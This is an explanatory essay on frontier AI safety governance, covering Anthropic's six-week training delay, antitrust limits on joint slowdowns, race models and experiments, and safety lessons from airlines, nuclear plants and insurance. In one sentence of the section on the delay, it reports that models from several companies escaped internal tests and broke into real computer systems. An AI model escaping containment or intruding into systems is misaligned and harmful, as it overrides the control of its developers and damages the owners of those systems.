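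The OpenAI dispute is about how to read one requirement, which OpenAI both wrote and was the first to interpret. Under California's law, a court might have a role in such disputes. But Anthropic handles its legal duties in a separate document, so it could depart from its Responsible Scaling Policy without necessarily breaking the law.

On 24 November 2026 Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Some thought they could fix the problem, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe. It is impossible to tell from such a report how common these fears are, but they deserve attention because the employees have seen models that outsiders have not,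 and many of them stand to lose money if their company slows down.

### Six weeks

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay its next model by at least six weeks. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), the company moved the start of pretraining, the first stage of training, from November to January to improve security and the model's alignment with human values. Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the decision and that the company would extend the delay if progress by January was not good enough.

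Anthropic had also held back the general release of new models until it improved the filters that detect misuse, and had restricted its own employees' use of one model while it strengthened its monitoring. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, describes the six weeks as a delay to a release, apparently treating these separate decisions as one. He also reports that Anthropic would try waiting two weeks before using a new frontier model to train later ones. That summer, models from several companies had escaped from internal tests, and some had broken into real computer systems.

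Six weeks is a substantial part of a lead over other American companies that Amodei puts at a few months, but it slows progress only modestly. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had recently estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. A company that works twice as fast but stops completely for six weeks still makes about 1.8 times as much progress in a year as it used to. Anthropic did not stop completely, since its staff could continue with other research.

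The delay matters more as evidence about motives, because Anthropic acted without waiting for its competitors to do the same. It had gone public eleven days earlier in the largest initial public offering on record, which raised $81 billion. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Other news may have moved the price, but investors evidently did not see the delay as a disaster.

### Investors and the bodies meant to restrain them

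AI companies buy chips years before they know what the chips will earn. Suppose a company spends $40 billion on chips that stay competitive for four years. It must recover more than $800 million a month to break even on them, and a six-week delay uses up about $1.15 billion of their useful life. The chips can serve existing customers in the meantime, so the real loss is smaller, but the company will still find long pauses hard to accept.

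A share offering raises money and brings in many new owners who expect a return. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, which had been preparing its own offering, said it would not go public in 2026 while it continued its safety work. Both companies also have unusual legal structures meant to let them put their missions ahead of profit.

| Structure | Legal power | Main limit |
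|---|---|---|
| Public benefit corporation (both companies) | Directors may weigh a public purpose against shareholders' returns | Does not force them to choose safety, and only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Trustees with no financial stake can choose a majority of the board | Cannot itself stop a release by law, and a large enough majority of shareholders can change its powers |
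| OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit | Appoints and can remove the directors of the business, and its safety committee can halt a release | Someone has to be willing to use these powers against the company's staff and investors |

The first form protects directors from shareholder lawsuits whether they give up profit for safety or safety for profit, so it does not block any decision by itself.

The entry for Anthropic's trust describes the design the company published in 2023. The trust's other powers come from the Responsible Scaling Policy. The trust must approve a Risk Report that relies heavily on comparisons with competitors, it approves the choice of outside reviewers, and it can demand a review. But the board only has to consult the trust before changing that policy. The trust's lasting influence comes from choosing directors, and stopping a launch that way would be slow.

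OpenAI's foundation has the stronger veto on paper. Its safety committee can stop a release even if the model passes the company's own thresholds, under terms settled with the attorneys general of Delaware and California in October 2025. But a legal power can be hard to use when employees and investors oppose it, as the nonprofit's board found in November 2023. The board dismissed Sam Altman, as it was legally entitled to do, and he returned within days, after most of the staff threatened to leave and investors pressed for his return. The board had not accused him of releasing a dangerous model, so the episode did not directly test a safety veto.

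### Sincere or self-serving?

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to slow automated AI development. They cited "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling for a slower pace. He wanted independent evaluators inside each company, joint control of the pace by industry and democratic governments, and talks with China. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest American developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind responded in public.

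President Trump dismissed the calls for regulation and asked why companies would want rules that might bankrupt them. On 29 September he and six companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026) summed up its terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

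Critics saw self-interest in the companies' proposals. Amodei had written that the government need not take part in safety talks between companies, but should allow them by issuing a "narrow waiver" of competition law. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would grant one to such powerful companies.

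Their suspicion has an economic basis. A company in a safety race would rather have everyone slow down than slow down alone, just as a company in a price war would rather have everyone raise prices than raise only its own. If the four leaders agreed to release new models half as often, each could save billions on training while customers kept paying for the old ones. The leaders would also be less likely to lose their places to a newcomer. An executive could therefore propose the same agreement out of concern for safety or to protect profits.

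The companies' actions without an agreement are better evidence. Anthropic's delay was costly and unilateral, and OpenAI put off its share offering, though it may have had other reasons. The content of the proposals matters too. In his November essay, Amodei calls for laws that would require outside tests and let the government block dangerous training, including Anthropic's own. A company seeking a comfortable private arrangement has little reason to want that kind of oversight. Large companies can bear the cost of inspections more easily than small ones, though, so the proposal could still benefit Anthropic commercially.

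Both motives are probably at work, in different proportions at different companies. The request for private talks under a waiver deserves the most suspicion, because such talks would leave the companies to supervise one another. The case for binding rules does not depend on whether Amodei is sincere.

### May competitors agree to slow down?

American competition law allows a company to slow down by itself, but competitors who agree to slow down together may break the law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements, such as price-fixing, without considering the reasons for them. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", by weighing whether the agreement does competition more harm than good.

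Safety is a weaker defence to an antitrust claim than one might expect. In the 1970s the National Society of Professional Engineers barred its members from bidding against one another on price, arguing that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous structures. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1978, holding that the rule of reason does not allow a defence that competition is itself harmful, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. AI companies that justify a joint slowdown by citing the dangers of racing would be making a very similar argument.

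Four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay. In *Buist v. Anthropic*, they allege that the companies illegally agreed to improve their products more slowly, and they want triple damages and an injunction. They have no leaked documents. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains that the complaint treats Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance. It cites his request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk. Altman had said that OpenAI would not wait for an exemption, and a colleague of his then confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

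The plaintiffs do not claim that the safety concerns are fake. They accept that each company may slow down on its own, and that all of them may ask the government for regulation or an exemption, according to Huamani's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Their case looks weak in places. Executives who publicly praise the same idea have not necessarily agreed to do anything, and METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed makes it harder to argue that customers got a product that improved more slowly. But if a court accepted that public statements can form such an agreement, companies might also worry about making conditional promises. Anthropic's promise to delay if all its competitors are careful could then look like an invitation to those competitors to join an agreement.

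In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) put the question to a group of competition experts. The most common answer was that the companies need no exemption but that guidance from the authorities would help. Several experts thought the rule of reason could already distinguish narrow cooperation on safety from an agreement to hold back products, and one suggested working through a standards body. Another objected that regulators lack the expertise to weigh safety benefits against harm to competition and, after the engineers' case, may also lack the legal authority. One warned that industries have long used safety as a pretext for standards that keep competitors out.

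On this view, companies can probably share research on safeguards and develop common tests, as long as each decides for itself when to train and release its models. An agreement on pace is much riskier. The companies could describe a specific plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, in which the department says whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. The letter would not stop private plaintiffs like the four subscribers from suing. The companies would need an exemption from Congress to prevent such suits, and hardly any of the Chamber's experts wanted one.

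## Does competition reduce safety? Experiments, models and industry records

The case for letting AI companies slow down together depends on the claim that competition makes them less careful. People have made the same claim about airlines and nuclear power stations. But competition can also make firms more careful, because a firm whose product fails may lose customers or income to its rivals. An experiment, two economic models and the safety records of two American industries give some idea of when to expect each effect.

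### A race for £2

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, analysed the choices of 338 people who played online in pairs, each running a company in a technology race. In every round, both players simultaneously chose safe or unsafe development. A safe choice moved the company forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved it one and a half steps and paid slightly more immediately. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so the average race should take nine rounds. The player who had gone further won a prize worth £2, and players who tied split it.

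Unsafe choices also raised the chance of a "setback", which wiped out a player's earnings from the race. Only a player who won or tied could suffer one. The chance was the player's share of unsafe choices multiplied by a maximum probability, which was the only thing that differed between the three groups.

| Maximum chance of a setback | Participants | Unsafe choices after the first round |
|---|---|---|
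| 10% | 97 | 64% |
| 60% | 105 | 56% |
| 90% | 136 | 56% |

The researchers predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and that a player's general taste for gambling would help explain unsafe choices. Neither prediction held. The researchers later added the 10% group, whose members did take more risks.

The prize may explain why 60% and 90% made so little difference. If both players choose safe in every round of a nine-round race, they tie and earn £1.18 each. If one of them instead makes a single unsafe choice, he wins the whole prize unless he has a setback. Even in the 90% group, the chance of that is only 10%, so his expected earnings rise to £1.99. His rival has the same incentive, and if both always choose unsafe, they can expect about 14p each. In the 10% group, by contrast, two players who always chose unsafe would expect to earn slightly more than two who always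 chose safe.

"Drives" in the paper's title is too strong a word for the effect of falling behind, which comes from an analysis that the researchers had not planned. After a round in which both players had chosen safe, each step that a player was behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. This result is only just statistically significant by the usual standard, and it is not significant if the analysis leaves out what players did in the first round. The effect also depends on the player's own last move, since among players who had just chosen unsafe, those in the lead were, if anything, slightly more likely to do so again.

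The evidence that players copied their rivals is better. When a player had chosen safe and the two were roughly level, the player's odds of choosing unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just done so. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that this is still a correlation, because each choice depends on the whole race so far.

The experiment shows how people behave in a race, but not whether competition made them less careful, because every participant had a rival and the rivalry was equally strong in every group. A setback in the game hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas much of the harm from a real accident falls on outsiders, which should make companies more willing to take risks. But companies also have regulators, safety engineers and reputations to protect for longer than the game's nine rounds, which should make them more careful. Copying is the behaviour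 most likely to carry over to companies, since several AI companies' safety frameworks already allow it.

### What a month's delay costs in a race

Theorists described this kind of race long before anyone ran the experiment. The work on AI goes back to *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), in which Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman showed how the value of being first can weaken a developer's incentive to be safe. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to work out how much of the pressure comes from the contest itself.

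Gan's model covers three AI companies in the period between an AI that can automate machine learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company decides what share of its computing power to devote to making its AI systems more capable. A larger share gets it to the more advanced AI sooner but leaves less time to learn how to make the systems safe. A catastrophe at any company destroys the value of all three. If there is no catastrophe, one company wins a commercial prize worth half of everything at stake, and arriving earlier improves a company's odds of winning it.

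Suppose one of the companies considers waiting another month. The wait costs it 0.25% of the value of its stake, because money that arrives later is worth less, and another 2.5% because its odds of winning the prize fall. The wait must therefore reduce the danger by at least 2.75% to be worthwhile. But a company that waits alone removes only a third of the danger that all three would remove by waiting together. It will wait only if a month's delay by all three would reduce the danger by three times 2.75%, or about 8.3%. If a common rule makes all three wait, nobody loses ground, and a reduction of 0.25% is enough. A month that would make everyone 5% safer is therefore worth taking for the group, and each company on its own will refuse it. (The percentages measure cumulative hazard, which is close to the probability of catastrophe when the risk is small.)

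Gan splits the 8.3% into 0.25 percentage points for discounting, 0.50 for harm to the other companies and 7.5 for the contest. The table shows the model's results without one or both of the last two components. The 37 months comes from applying Gan's formula for arrival dates.

| Situation | Reduction in danger needed to accept a month's delay | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
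| Companies race, and each counts a third of the danger it adds | 8.3% | 18 months | 75% |
| Companies race, but each counts all the danger it adds | 2.75% | About 37 months | 33% |
| No reward for speed, and each counts a third of the danger | 0.75% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule for all three | 0.25% | 69 months | 6% |

Removing the contest from the race first closes 91% of the gap between a 75% risk and a 6% risk. If the companies already count all the danger they add, removing the contest closes only the last 39% of the gap. The order matters because the contest and the companies' failure to count that danger multiply each other's effects. The two figures average 65%, or 44% if the danger at full speed is 25% instead of 75%.

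These figures are illustrative, not measured. Gan took the 75% and the 18 months from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then made the contest just strong enough for the companies to race at that speed. The contest's share is therefore whatever discounting and harm to others left unexplained. "Harm to others" covers only the money that the other two companies would lose, and the model leaves out the people a catastrophe might kill. If each company also had to pay for those deaths, the same prize would tempt it much less, so the split probably understates how much the neglected harm matters.

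The direction of the results is more believable than their size. The chance of catastrophe rises with the number of competing companies, from 53% for two to 75% for three and 81% for four. Requiring every company to spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5% lowers the risk only to 54%, because the companies respond by racing faster. The same safety work under a common rule would lower it to 4%. Gan concludes that the White House accord of September 2026 will not slow the companies down, because it has no provisions on speed.

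The model also bears on Anthropic's argument that a company that pauses alone might make the world more dangerous. When one of Gan's companies slows to the pace of the common rule, the other two slow down a little, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction the common rule achieves. However, each company in the model has its own supply of computing power that rivals cannot take, so the model leaves out Anthropic's worry about losing customers and staff to competitors.

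### Travel agencies with chatbots

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) gets a more encouraging result for a different part of the AI business. Tsoy models a company that provides an AI system to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot to answer customers. The chatbot saves the agencies money but sometimes makes mistakes, for example by giving unqualified legal advice about a cancelled booking. Each mistake leads to fines or damages the agency's reputation. Both the agencies and the provider can buy extra safety training to make mistakes rarer. Tsoy deliberately leaves out catastrophes.

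Suppose four agencies offer services that score 0.5 on a similarity scale from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). When one agency makes its chatbot more reliable, its costs fall and it takes business from the others. By Tsoy's formulas, the other three lose a total of $1 for every $2 it gains, so the industry as a whole gains only $1. Because each agency considers only its own gain, it buys more safety training than the four would choose to maximise their joint profit. If doubling the training halves the number of mistakes, each agency buys 41% more than it would under that joint choice.

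Tsoy finds that competing agencies do more for safety than the same agencies would do as a cartel. Although this is more than suits the industry, the four agencies in this example train their chatbots about 6% too little once customers' gains from lower agency costs are counted. Even this comparison ignores the direct harm that mistakes do to customers. Adding competitors also reduces what each agency does. Going from two agencies to four cuts each one's safety training by about an eighth, because each sells less and so earns less from every improvement.

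The provider has a weaker incentive because it does not pay for mistakes and benefits from a safer model only by charging the agencies more. They bargain over the fee, so the provider keeps only part of the gain. If it keeps half, and must do four times as much training to double the benefit to the agencies, it will do about a quarter of the training that would be best for the provider and the agencies together. As long as the agencies also train their own chatbots, they make up the shortfall, and the main harm is wasted money, since each agency pays separately for similar work. If they rely entirely on the provider, the shortfall makes the chatbots less safe. In the economic model, shifting some of the agencies' existing liability to the provider does not help, because the provider passes the cost back to them in higher fees.

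Gan and Tsoy disagree because safety affects a firm's competitive position differently in their models. In Tsoy's model, a travel agency that makes its chatbot safer gets ahead of its rivals, while in Gan's, an AI company that stops to make its model safer falls behind. Tsoy also makes the generous assumption that safety training never makes the chatbot less useful or delays its launch. Both could be right about the same company. A business like OpenAI could work hard to stop its models from misleading the people its customers serve, while rushing to develop abilities that nobody knows how to control.

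### Airlines with thin profits

Nobody has tested either model on real AI companies, but airlines have decades of accident records. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, followed 35 large American passenger airlines between 1957 and 1986 to see whether those that earned less in one year had more accidents in the next. Using the previous year's profits matters because an accident can itself reduce profits that year. Rose defined an accident as an event that caused a death, a serious injury or substantial damage to the aircraft. She used a statistical model designed for counts of rare events, and allowed for the number and length of flights, the airline's experience, foreign airports, conditions in Alaska and anything that affected every airline in a given year.

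An operating margin 7.6 percentage points higher, a typical difference in the sample, was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents. For an airline with the average accident rate of the early 1980s, this means 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. Accident rates were already falling by about 7% a year, so an airline whose margin dropped by 7.6 points lost about a year of safety improvement.

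That estimate is less than twice its standard error, so chance could explain it. But the estimated link became stronger and more precise when Rose compared each airline with its own average over the years, so the whole pattern is unlikely to come from some managers being good at both profits and safety. The effect seemed strongest among the smaller airlines in the sample, for which the same rise in margin went with roughly 15% to 20% fewer accidents. Among the largest it was close to zero. Rose suggests that large airlines may find it easier to raise money in a bad year, or the safety regulator may give them less freedom to cut back.

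The study measures profits, not competition, so it supports the fear about competition only if competition makes airlines less profitable. In 1978 the United States stopped controlling fares and routes, which allowed more competition and could have lowered profits. Rose found no rise in accident risk afterwards. An article from the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, reports an average of 6.3 fatal accidents a year before the change and 3.8 after it. Raw averages like these prove little, since flying had long been getting safer, but they are hard to reconcile with a large decline in safety.

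### Nuclear plants with new owners

American nuclear power provides a cleaner test because only about half of the country's reactors moved to competitive markets. From the late 1990s, electricity companies sold these reactors to firms that earned the market price for their power. The other reactors stayed with utilities whose regulated prices were based on their costs. Critics expected the new owners to neglect safety.

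Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, used difference-in-differences to compare plants that changed hands with plants that did not. For example, if faults fell from 10 a year to 6 at the plants that were sold and from 10 to 8 at the others, the estimated effect of the sales would be a fall of 2 a year, because faults would probably have fallen by the other 2 without the sales. The study also adjusted for differences in the plants' size and technology.

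The reactors with new owners had fewer unplanned changes in power, which are a sign of malfunction. They also had fewer fires and serious enforcement actions, and their workers received less radiation. In an article about the study, Hausman (2014) calls the estimates noisy because such events are rare, so they are better evidence against a large decline in safety than for an improvement. Zhen Lei and Chen-Hao Tsai raised several issues when they repeated the analysis, and Hausman replied in *Comment* (2019). Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram separately found that generation rose by 10 percentage points after the sales, or more than 40 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so the new owners did not reduce accidents by running the reactors less.

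Hausman's explanation is that a fault became more expensive for the owner. A running reactor produces electricity much more cheaply than the fossil-fuel plants it competes with. Suppose a 1,000-megawatt reactor makes $20 on each megawatt-hour. Each idle day costs the owner $480,000, and a two-week shutdown costs $6.7 million before repairs. A utility that could recover its costs through regulated prices lost less from a shutdown.

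This works only if a regulator can force a dangerous plant to shut down, and Hausman says the result might not hold under weaker regulation. Hausman also could not measure the risk of a meltdown, and used small faults as a guide to it. Evans faced the same difficulty with train crashes after British rail privatisation.

### When competition makes firms careful

Competition rewards whatever helps a firm win, which in some markets includes safety. The table compares the four markets on the points that seem to matter most.

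| Market | Who pays for failures | How soon they show | Can buyers tell? | Does the winner take most? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity from reactors | The owner for shutdowns, mostly the public for a meltdown | Faults quickly, meltdowns almost never | No, but shutdowns cost the owner sales anyway | No |
| Air travel | Partly the airline | Sometimes years after a cut in maintenance | Rarely | No |
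| Travel agencies' chatbots | The agency, by Tsoy's assumption | Often within days | Often | No |
| The most capable AI | Everyone, in a catastrophe | Possibly too late to correct | Hardly | Perhaps |

Competition gives a reactor's owner a good reason to maintain the pumps, because every failure costs money. If well-kept pumps also prevent meltdowns, the neighbours are safer as a side effect. But a precaution that is useful only in a meltdown earns the owner nothing. The same probably applies to AI companies, whose business customers will complain about wrong answers long before anyone can observe a catastrophic risk.

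The timing of failures matters most for firms short of money. Hausman warns that the owner of a reactor about to close may skip repairs because it has no future profits to protect. Rose's results for smaller airlines are consistent with this. Competition between financially healthy firms may do little harm to safety, but a price war that leaves some of them close to bankruptcy is more worrying, particularly if worn parts will not fail until the firm no longer exists.

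Airlines have about three accidents per million departures, so passengers cannot learn from experience which ones are dangerous. A travel agency's customer, however, may discover within days that the agency's chatbot gave a wrong answer. For competition to reward safety, buyers must also care about the danger, and many chatbot users preferred a flattering version even though it was riskier.

The size of the winner's share may matter more than the number of competitors. If players in the online race had divided the £2 prize according to how far each had gone, a player in the 90% group who made one unsafe choice against a safe rival would have expected £1.11, less than the £1.18 from staying safe. This would have removed the financial incentive to make that choice. In Gan's model, halving the effect of a head start on a company's odds of winning similarly reduces the chance of catastrophe from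 75% to 49%.

Nobody knows how much being first in AI is worth. The leading companies are only months apart, according to Amodei, so customers can often switch when a better model appears. The rewards may therefore be easier to share than the companies fear. But each company decides how fast to move based on how much it believes being first is worth, and it may learn that it was wrong only after it has taken the risks.

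## Insurers as safety inspectors: nuclear plants and frontier AI

A precaution against a meltdown or an AI catastrophe saves a company nothing in most years, because the disaster would probably not have happened anyway. With insurance, the precaution can save money even in those years, because an insurer that would have to pay for the disaster charges a premium every year and may lower it if the company becomes safer. A manager who plans to leave in three years can more easily ignore a 1-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe than a premium that comes out of this year's budget.

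Insurance can also create moral hazard, making a company less careful because somebody else pays for its accidents. Insurance reduces harm only if the insurer does enough to make the company careful to outweigh this effect. Insurers often fail to do so, either because they cannot see which precautions a customer takes or because contesting claims costs them less than preventing accidents.

### Who pays for a nuclear accident

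Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 to encourage private investment in nuclear power. Plant owners must carry insurance for harm to the public, and the law caps what they can owe after an accident. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal safety regulator, describes the current arrangement in *Nuclear Insurance*.

| Source of money | Amount | When owners pay |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance for the site | $500 million | A premium every year |
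| Shared pool of 95 reactors | Up to $158 million per reactor, about $15 billion in all | Only after an accident that costs more than $500 million |
| Surcharge on the same reactors | Up to $7.9 million each, about $750 million in all | If a court finds that claims may exceed the other two sums |

Together these come to about $16.3 billion. If an accident does more harm than that, Congress has to decide whether to provide further relief.

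The yearly premium is small, averaging about $1.1 million in 2025 for a site with one reactor, according to figures quoted in *Nuclear Liability*. At that price, insurers would lose money if a typical site needed the full $500 million of cover more than about once in 450 years. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) gives American Nuclear Insurers, the insurers' pool that sells this cover, as an example of a careful specialist. The pool employs nuclear engineers, inspects the plants and adjusts each premium to what the inspectors find.

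In the shared pool, by contrast, every reactor contributes equally, whoever caused the accident (Congressional Research Service, 2025). Suppose a meltdown does $10 billion of harm to the public. Private insurance pays the first $500 million, and the pool covers the other $9.5 billion, which comes to $100 million per reactor. The owner of the reactor that melted down pays the pool no more than the owner of one a thousand miles away. The pool therefore gives each owner only a weak reason to be careful, but a strong reason to worry about safety at everyone else's reactors.

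Congress added the pool in 1975, but the reactor owners did not start policing one another until after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979. Trout points out that the owners would have paid into the pool only after a disaster, and that they built an effective system for policing one another after they had experienced a disaster and begun paying a joint insurer in advance. The timing of the payments may have mattered, but the accident probably mattered more.

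### Grades behind closed doors

Before the Three Mile Island accident, each nuclear utility had behaved like an "island unto itself", as Rees puts it in *Hostages of Each Other*. The owners learned that one company's accident could ruin them all, because the public and the government did not distinguish between good and bad operators. The reaction to Three Mile Island kept the American industry from expanding for more than thirty years.

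This fear can lead companies to hide problems as well as fix them. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, damaging evidence about both companies began to come out. Other plant owners pressed for a settlement, according to Trout, and the case ended abruptly.

The owners responded more usefully by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979 to inspect their plants. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO in 2011 as a possible model for oil companies. INPO inspected every site every two years with a team of about 20. A third of the team were INPO's own staff, a third were on loan from the industry for up to two years, and the rest came from other companies' plants for that one inspection. They spent two weeks on site and several more preparing and reviewing their findings. INPO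 could hire good engineers because, unlike a government agency, it could match the industry's salaries.

INPO then graded each site from 1, the best, to 5. Every November its president gathered the utilities' chief executives in a private room and read out all the grades. A chief executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain it on the spot, and a 5 meant shutting the plant down. At dinner afterwards, INPO congratulated only the plants with a 1, which one former executive compared to winning an Academy Award. INPO still holds the conference, and the chair of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) spoke there in November 2025, according to Nuclear News' *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026).

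The grades also affect what owners pay for insurance. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer owned by its customers, covers nearly all American nuclear plants against damage to their own property. It charged highly rated plants less. Its staff could read the grades at INPO's office but could not take copies away. No utility had ever left INPO, and one that did would have had to arrange equally strict oversight or risk losing its cover.

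NEIL pays for the owner's losses, such as a wrecked reactor or lost production, but not for harm to the neighbours. A precaution that protects the public therefore earns the discount only if it also protects the plant. Most precautions against a meltdown do both, but an evacuation plan, for example, protects only the public.

INPO also depended on the government. From 1984 its inspectors reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where operators had been sleeping on the job. For more than two years, peer pressure alone failed to produce a response that satisfied INPO, and then the NRC ordered the plant to shut. When the owner proposed a plan to restart, a panel convened by INPO condemned it, and several top executives lost their jobs in 1988.

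The commission credits INPO with part of the industry's improvement since then, including far fewer emergency shutdowns. Nobody can say how large that part is, because every American plant belonged to INPO and the NRC also became stricter after 1979. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has asked whether INPO has a conflict of interest, since the companies it inspects fund it. Outsiders cannot easily check, because INPO does not publish the grades.

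### The hole at Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found a hole about the size of a football in the reactor's steel lid. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through a cracked tube and eaten through about six inches of steel. Only a thin stainless steel lining held back the highly pressurized water. If the lining had burst, the plant would have depended on its emergency cooling to prevent a meltdown. A reviewer for the Society of Environmental Journalists calls the episode a "near-disaster".

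The NRC had warned owners the previous August that similar tubes were cracking elsewhere, and wanted those at the most vulnerable plants inspected by the end of the year. Davis-Besse's owner, FirstEnergy, asked to wait until it shut the plant for refuelling in the spring. NRC staff drafted an order to close the plant, then agreed to let it run until 16 February. The agency's inspector general later concluded that they had done so largely to spare FirstEnergy the cost.

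There had been signs for years. Photographs from 2000 showed rust-coloured deposits on the lid, and rust had clogged filters inside the reactor building so fast that workers had to keep changing them. NRC inspectors worked at the plant full time and INPO teams visited regularly, but none of them traced the rust in the filters to the lid.

The delay was profitable in the short run. If a 900-megawatt reactor makes $20 on each megawatt-hour, running it for 47 more days is worth about $20 million. The NRC fined FirstEnergy $5.45 million in 2005. The following year, the company's nuclear division agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution and admitted that employees had misled the regulator. The two-year shutdown cost roughly $600 million in repairs and replacement power, far more than these penalties, which fits Hausman's explanation of why reactor owners try to avoid faults.

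FirstEnergy was subject to all the incentives the industry had created since 1979, including the grades, the discounts and the fear of ruining other operators. These did not prevent a near-disaster, because a grade or a premium can reflect only what inspectors notice. One such event among about a hundred reactors does not make INPO useless, but it happened after two decades of inspections, in an industry with few designs and well-understood physics.

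### When insurers make companies safer

Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance and so has a stake in the paper's conclusion, although it did not fund the research. The paper collects evidence from many industries and argues that insurers can contribute most to safety where an accident would be rare, very large and harmful to outsiders. Customers can stop buying a product they fear, and companies learn quickly from frequent accidents, but neither helps much with a disaster that has never happened and would mostly hurt people who don't buy the product.

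Even then, the insurer has to think prevention is worth the effort. It is more likely to do so if it has a few large customers, specialises in one industry or belongs to the companies it insures. People in the insurance trade told Trout that policies above about $100 million get far more attention than smaller ones. If a company owes money only when somebody proves that it was careless, the insurer may save more by contesting claims than by preventing accidents. Strict liability leaves less to contest because claimants don't have to prove carelessness.

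| Type of insurance | What researchers found | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Oil spills and leaking storage tanks | Less harm | Losses are rare and large |
| Small, frequent pollution | At best a slight improvement, and sometimes more pollution | Small claims justify little effort |
| Drivers who let their insurer monitor them | They became 30% safer | The insurer can see how they drive |
| Cyberattacks | Insurers hired lawyers who kept damaging findings secret | Secrecy costs less than better security |
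| Discrimination by employers | Insurers mostly taught employers how to avoid lawsuits | The insurer pays for lawsuits, not for discrimination |
| Asbestos | Huge claims arrived decades after people breathed it in | Premiums could not respond in time |

The evidence is mixed even within car insurance. Monitored drivers improved, but another study that Trout cites found strong signs that insurance in general makes people drive less carefully. Few studies can separate the insurer's effect from what its customers would have done anyway. The pattern in the table is plausible, but nobody has tested it on a new technology.

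### What AI insurance covers

At the end of 2025, ordinary business policies probably covered many small AI accidents, such as a chatbot giving a customer false information. The policies rarely mentioned AI, and American courts usually read unclear wording in the policyholder's favour. In response, some insurers had begun to exclude AI, and Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording, was introducing exclusions for generative AI. Others, including start-ups such as Armilla and established insurers such as Munich Re and Chubb, were selling special cover for AI.

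The new policies cover small and medium-sized accidents that hurt a company's customers. Trout thinks it is "all but guaranteed" that existing policies exclude war-like acts, radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure. A business could therefore insure against its chatbot's mistakes, but an AI company could not buy meaningful cover for the catastrophes described in its safety framework.

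No law required frontier AI companies to have such insurance when Trout wrote, either. Some narrower requirements exist, such as California's rule that companies testing driverless cars must show they could pay $5 million in claims, through insurance or other means. That amount is reasonable for a car crash but tiny compared with the harm that frontier AI companies warn about.

### A compulsory policy for catastrophes

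Trout proposes that the few companies developing the most capable models be required to carry at least about $2 billion of cover for specified catastrophes. The insurer could not exclude attacks with biological weapons or the failure of a power grid. It would need a high rating for financial strength, and it could not be a "captive", a subsidiary that insures only its parent. Without that last rule, Google or Microsoft would insure itself, and nobody outside the company would inspect anything.

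Insurers told Trout they might charge 6% to 10% of the sum insured each year for a policy of a few hundred million dollars, roughly 30 to 45 times the rate for a nuclear site. They would probably refuse to sell policies above $500 million. Trout would therefore encourage the AI companies to form a mutual like NEIL, and threaten to make insurers provide the cover jointly, at higher prices, if the companies did not.

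Suppose a catastrophe would cost an AI company $5 billion, and its managers think there is a 0.4% chance of one each year. A safeguard costing $30 million a year would cut that chance to 0.3%. By the managers' estimate, this would reduce expected losses by $5 million a year, so they reject the safeguard.

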